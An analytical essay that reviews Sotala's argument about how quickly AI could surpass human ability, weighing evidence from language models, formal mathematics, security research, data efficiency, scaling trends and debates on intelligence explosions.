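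Conversational AI supports Sotala's argument much better. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text and being corrected by what the writer wrote, much as a chess player can study a recorded game by guessing each move before checking it. Training this way on much of what people have put online gave the models fluent conversation and broad knowledge without contact with the people they were learning about.

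Developers did add some contact afterward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write sample answers and rank the model's own. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. So Hibbard was right that interaction adds something the records lack. But the amount needed was very small compared with the text the model had already learned from, and a few dozen people could supply it, so the need for interaction would hardly slow a takeoff.

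### Mathematics

In 2017, theorem provers could often identify which steps in a proof were valid but not which were worth taking. Sotala proposed combining them with the "artificial intuition" of deep reinforcement learning, which might eventually produce superhuman mathematical ability.

DeepMind built almost exactly this with AlphaProof, a system that works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hubert and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. A neural network suggested steps, Lean checked them, and the network learned from the proofs that succeeded. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad,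 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored at silver-medal level, but it took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get nine hours for all six.

In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary language rather than Lean. Sotala was right that a machine could learn mathematical intuition from worked examples, but combining that intuition with a theorem prover turned out to be only one way to use it.

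By late 2026 AI was settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of this result with no human input.

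The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. Here Lean certified the finished result, whereas in AlphaProof it also supplied the feedback for training. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Mathematics has supported Sotala's view more fully than the other fields he named. Its literature is recorded, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anything that happens outside the computer. For the same reasons, mathematics is a poor guide to fields where answers are harder to check.

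### Software security

Software has a similar advantage, because an AI can often run a program to find out whether a suspected flaw is real. By mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The count doesn't measure how serious the flaws are, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Still, an increase this large fits Sotala's prediction that AI could master the field without much outside contact.

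Repairs have been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed, though some of the reports may have been recent. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

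Hibbard's objection partly holds here, but it applies more to acting than to learning. An AI can learn to find flaws from code alone, but whoever maintains the software still has to accept a repair, test it and release it to users. Sotala's reply covers only the time an AI needs to become skilled.

### Learning from small amounts of data

Sotala suggested that an AI might absorb vast datasets and also "learn from superhumanly small amounts of data". His claim about small amounts of data fits the record less well than his other claims about learning.

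In the preprint, Sotala compared roughly a year of training for AlphaGo with Lee Sedol's two decades as a professional and described a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed. He cut the passage from the revised manuscript. The comparison measures learning time, but humans need less data. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times as many in three days.

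The gap in language is far larger. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on little text, allows up to 100 million words, about what a child encounters by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on around 15 trillion tokens, on the order of 100,000 times as much. People also learn from sight, sound and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model reads in training. This visual data may explain some of what children know about objects, but blind children also learn to speak with far fewer than trillions of words.

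Part of the gap comes from how developers choose to train. They have had plenty of text and limited computing power, so they had little reason to use text efficiently. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied the opposite case, where data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. They trained several models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, with much stronger safeguards against memorization, and combined them. They estimated that with enough computing power this would match a standard method given about five times as much data. This supports Sotala's idea that more analysis can extract more from each experience, but a factor of five is small compared with 100,000.

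Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models generalize dramatically worse than people do, which he considered a fundamental problem. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the figures.

An AI model can also learn from material in a user's prompt, without changing its parameters, and at this kind of learning it compares much better with people. Google's *Gemini 1.5* report (2024) tested this with Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found that nearly all of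 the benefit came from the translated examples and hardly any from the grammatical explanations. The model seems to have learned from little data, but with less use of the explanations than a linguist would make.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, tests this kind of learning more directly. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new case. At release, at least two people had solved each puzzle, while the best AI systems scored below 10%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%.

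An AI can now learn some new tasks from a few examples about as well as people can, but only after training on far more data than any person sees. People also bring a lifetime of earlier learning to a task, and arguably evolution's as well, so for a single task it is fairer to compare how well each learns from the examples in the prompt. The amount of training data matters more when earlier learning doesn't carry over. Sotala valued data efficiency because it would let an AI adapt quickly to new situations, which are the ones with the fewest records.

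### Waiting for experiments

In one way, Sotala conceded too much to Hibbard about physics, since records of old experiments can also teach an AI new things. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper and colleagues (2021) trained a system to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. The system could then predict the shapes of many other proteins about as accurately as an experiment. It did not have to wait for the experiments it learned from, because laboratories had already done them.

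For a new question, someone still has to do the experiment. In 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist" on a problem that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had been studying for years: how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days the system proposed the explanation that the team had reached but not yet published. It drew on one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer. The proposal was only a hypothesis, and people could recognize it as correct because the team had already done the laboratory work.

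The delay is clearest in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the first trial of whether the drug works. In it, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. The trial was small, and a larger one would have to confirm the result. Faster reasoning could have shortened the design of the drug, but patients would still have had to take it for 12 weeks.

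If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting for physical results, even instantaneous thinking can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/w. A project that is 80% waiting would go at most 1.25 times as fast. An AI could do better by running experiments in parallel or by choosing them well enough to need fewer. Needing fewer experiments is a form of data efficiency, so Sotala's claim about data efficiency, the least successful of his claims about learning, matters most in the sciences where he conceded that records would not be enough.

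## How quickly could AI pass human ability?

Sotala expected AI to outperform human experts partly by running larger simulations, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how soon it could run them. These need more computing power, which can come from better hardware or more efficient software. He considered hardware progress hard to predict. He thought better algorithms could come mostly from theoretical and mathematical research, which an AI could do without waiting for the outside world. An AI could therefore specialize first in programming, mathematics and theoretical computer science, improve its own algorithms, and then run larger simulations on the same hardware.

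Sotala also thought that moderately larger simulations might drastically increase real-world capability. His evidence is that superforecasters can predict further ahead than others, which they probably do by choosing better factors rather than by running larger simulations.

AI has since taken the first step in this plan with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, a major result in theoretical computer science. But the result concerns how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem, and it doesn't obviously make AI cheaper to train. No theory reliably predicts which changes will improve a neural network, so researchers train models and compare them. Sotala partly allowed for this when he wrote of improving an AI's memory and attention through "relatively theoretical research and in-house experiments". In deep learning, such experiments can take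 a great deal of computing power, so an AI that excels at theory may still have to wait for hardware.

### The chimpanzee comparison

To show that limited improvements can have large effects, Sotala cites Yudkowsky's point that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argued that if every equal gain in intelligence required exponentially more hardware, a fourfold increase could not have produced the gap between chimpanzee and human intelligence. He also argued that if a bigger brain had been enough, human intelligence would have evolved sooner, because brain size responds quickly to selection. Better algorithms must therefore be responsible for much of the gap. Sotala notes that brain size seems to matter too, since it correlates at about 0.4 with general mental ability among people.

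The first conclusion depends on how one measures intelligence. A fourfold increase in brain size is two doublings. If each doubling adds an equal step in intelligence, humans are two steps above chimpanzees, but we can't tell from brain size how large a step is.

Hanson instead attributed the gap to humans' ability to accumulate culture. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he imagined people with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest, and expected ordinary people with a civilization behind them to outcompete the smarter group. Yudkowsky credited the mental architecture that lets humans, unlike other animals, accumulate culture at all. Both points can be true. They suggest that AI could start fast by learning from what people have recorded, but would then have no records from a superhuman civilization to learn from.

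According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, AI researcher Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff with his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so their failure at both is little evidence of how steeply ability rises with better brains. Once our ancestors could benefit from culture, selection began to favor the relevant abilities, and they improved quickly. AI developers select for useful abilities all along, so he expected smoother progress. In his "slow" takeoff, which is still dramatic by ordinary standards, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

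### From "days or weeks" to a condition

In the preprint, Sotala concluded that he had found no practical lower bound on the time AI would need to reach superhuman ability, apart from trivial ones such as that it couldn't happen "literally instantly". He added that takeover scenarios lasting "mere days or weeks" remained plausible. He dropped both statements after review. In the revised manuscript, he wrote that the speed depends on how soon better algorithms and hardware become available. Progress could be very fast if passing the human level mostly required scaling up the AI's simulations and streams of attention and, by implication, slower if it required new ideas.

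The change was an improvement, because failing to find a lower bound is weak evidence for speed. Its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a bound if one existed. Sotala looked at whether an AI would have to wait for feedback while it learned, but he did not estimate how long it takes to design an algorithm, train a large system or build a chip factory. If his search had a 90% chance of missing a real bound, someone who began at even odds between a fast and a slow takeoff should move only to about 53% for a fast one.

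The new condition doesn't fit well with the chimpanzee comparison. If Yudkowsky was right that a bigger brain was not enough to turn an ape into a human, then the only known route to human intelligence required new algorithms. An AI might also need new algorithms to pass the human level, which would slow it down under Sotala's condition. He could answer that a few small changes might be enough, but we can't tell from brain size how many changes evolution made inside the brain.

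### What scaling achieved

Deep learning soon tested part of this condition. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released a year later, had a similar design but over 100 times as many parameters, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how such gains depend on size. They tracked a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With the best use of computing power C, the loss fell roughly as C^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in computing power reduced it by about 11%. Developers could count on progress if they kept increasing computing power exponentially.

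According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used in machine learning doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, or about 65,000-fold over the eight years. So Sotala was right that scaling could take AI a long way without many new ideas. But the scaling took years because people had to make the chips, build the data centers and supply the electricity. Sotala's condition covers only the need for new ideas, while very fast scaling also requires a large amount of hardware that the AI can use at once. That is easier to imagine now than in 2017, since a company that found a much more efficient algorithm could run it immediately in data centers it already has.

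Progress has not slowed since. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In the *Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. It put the model above the trend, but one release is little evidence of a lasting acceleration.

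METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress more concretely. It times human experts on mostly software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before an AI model fails at it half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Going from one hour to an eight-hour day takes three doublings, or 21 months at that rate, so the trend has roughly held or sped up.

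### Verdicts on the 2008 debate

The importance of computing power is also the main reason *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) rates Hanson's predictions slightly above Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. An AI that needs only better algorithms could improve overnight in somebody's basement, but one that needs far more computing power has to buy or steal it, which takes longer and is easier to notice. Yudkowsky may still be right about what perfect algorithms could do on an old desktop, but he did not foresee how people would build AI.

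Hanson also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to pass easily between projects, and both happened. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, would lead nowhere, while Hanson had found it promising. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, but Hanson thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most directly over AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 system that learned Go without human games. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to prevent rapid gains, but that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of it and played better. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. The review points out that DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft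 II did need human games to get started. It also says this of OpenAI's Dota 2 system, but that system learned by playing against itself.

Language models are better evidence than any of these games because they are far more general. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which favors Hanson's view. But they absorbed it in months, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that human knowledge would hold an AI back for long.

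The gains have also spread among several companies, as Hanson expected. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. But people still direct the research at these companies, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once an AI could do the research without their direction.

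### Sotala on the need for new ideas

In 2025 Sotala returned to the question of whether scaling would be enough. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* described language models failing at tasks that a child could do. He asked several to solve a sliding puzzle in as few moves as possible. In Claude's answer, pieces vanished and reappeared, and GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution "carefully reasoned and optimized" when 15 moves were enough. But when he began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, wrote the code and found the 15-move solution.

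Sotala concluded that the models applied familiar patterns without noticing when a problem was different. He said that success on these puzzles would not change his mind, since developers could easily train for them. He would take the idea that scaling could lead to general AI more seriously if larger models' ability to generalize began improving at its earlier rate again. He was initially 70% confident that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would not change his conclusion. After readers objected, he cut this to 30% at most.

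Sotala predicted that models would keep improving in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but would produce few novel results and generalize poorly outside those fields. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 contradict his prediction about novel results, but it is less clear whether models generalize well elsewhere. The discoveries also don't show that scaling alone was enough, because training models to reason was to some degree a new idea. If AI needed a breakthrough, as Sotala thought, then by the condition in his 2017 paper AI should have been slow to arrive. Either AI needed less of a breakthrough than he thought, or new ideas can come quickly too.

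### Growth beyond the human level

We can't infer from fast progress up to human ability how fast AI would improve beyond it. Progress could slow down because AI would have fewer human examples to learn from and fewer people able to check its work, or speed up because AI would be doing more of the research. We can't tell which effect is larger by extrapolating a curve. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026.

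In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses that example to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Defenders of the idea therefore usually assume that the growth rate increases. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

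Bostrom derives such results from a simple relation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the AI's intelligence, O is the design effort spent improving it, and R is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Once AI does the design work, O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R is inversely proportional to I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows only linearly.

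Thorstad gives several reasons to expect R to rise. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so companies had to spend far more to keep up. Bottlenecks also limit the gains from improving any one part of a process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous, the whole runs only ten times as fast. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

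These are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue without limit, but a tenfold speed-up would still turn a decade of progress into a year. Thorstad grants that falling productivity may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Sotala's main conclusion requires only that AI substantially outperform people, and an advance of that size might be enough. Thorstad's objections count much more heavily against the preprint's timescale of "days or weeks". Sotala's argument for speed was that the evidence didn't rule it out, but Thorstad insists that defenders of explosive growth must show more than that.

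His last objection is that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But each 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the unit, which is also a problem for anyone who claims that intelligence will explode.

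Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure that had grown exponentially, and METR's task length is a reasonable candidate. It doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so task length grew a little more slowly than computing power. This exponential growth counters the claim that gains are only linear, but it shows no sign of the accelerating growth that Bostrom's model requires.

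### AI research by AI

AI already helps improve itself, writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of this research. They also urge companies to measure AI's contribution in a standard way, because outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs. Language models drafted most of the report, and people directed and checked the work.

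Automating a large share of the work may not speed it up much, because the rest still takes as long as before. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves algorithms with language models, to speed up the training of Gemini, the company's main AI model. AlphaEvolve made one important piece of the training code 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The AI had improved its own training, but by far too little to cause an intelligence explosion.

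Researchers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade 16 experienced programmers to use AI for each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's systems, but companies' estimates of their own speed-ups could still be wrong.

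The case for a much larger acceleration starts from the fact that software can be copied. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. The pace of progress then depends on r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even without more chips, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, found the evidence uncertain but thought r was probably above 1. This is a partial reply to Thorstad, because progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

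But the estimates of r come from years in which researchers' computing power was also growing. If AI companies had millions of AI researchers and the same number of chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well extra researchers can replace computing power. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model but could hardly replace each other in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. How far a software-driven takeoff could go therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems.

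Better judgment about which experiments to run would ease the shortage, but current models are weak at this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index.

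The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI that can't tell a good result from a bad one may build on its own mistakes when it tries to improve itself. Where a test gives a clear score, such as how fast a program runs, the AI can rely on that score instead of its own judgment. It would have more trouble deciding which questions are worth the computing power, and people still make many of those decisions.
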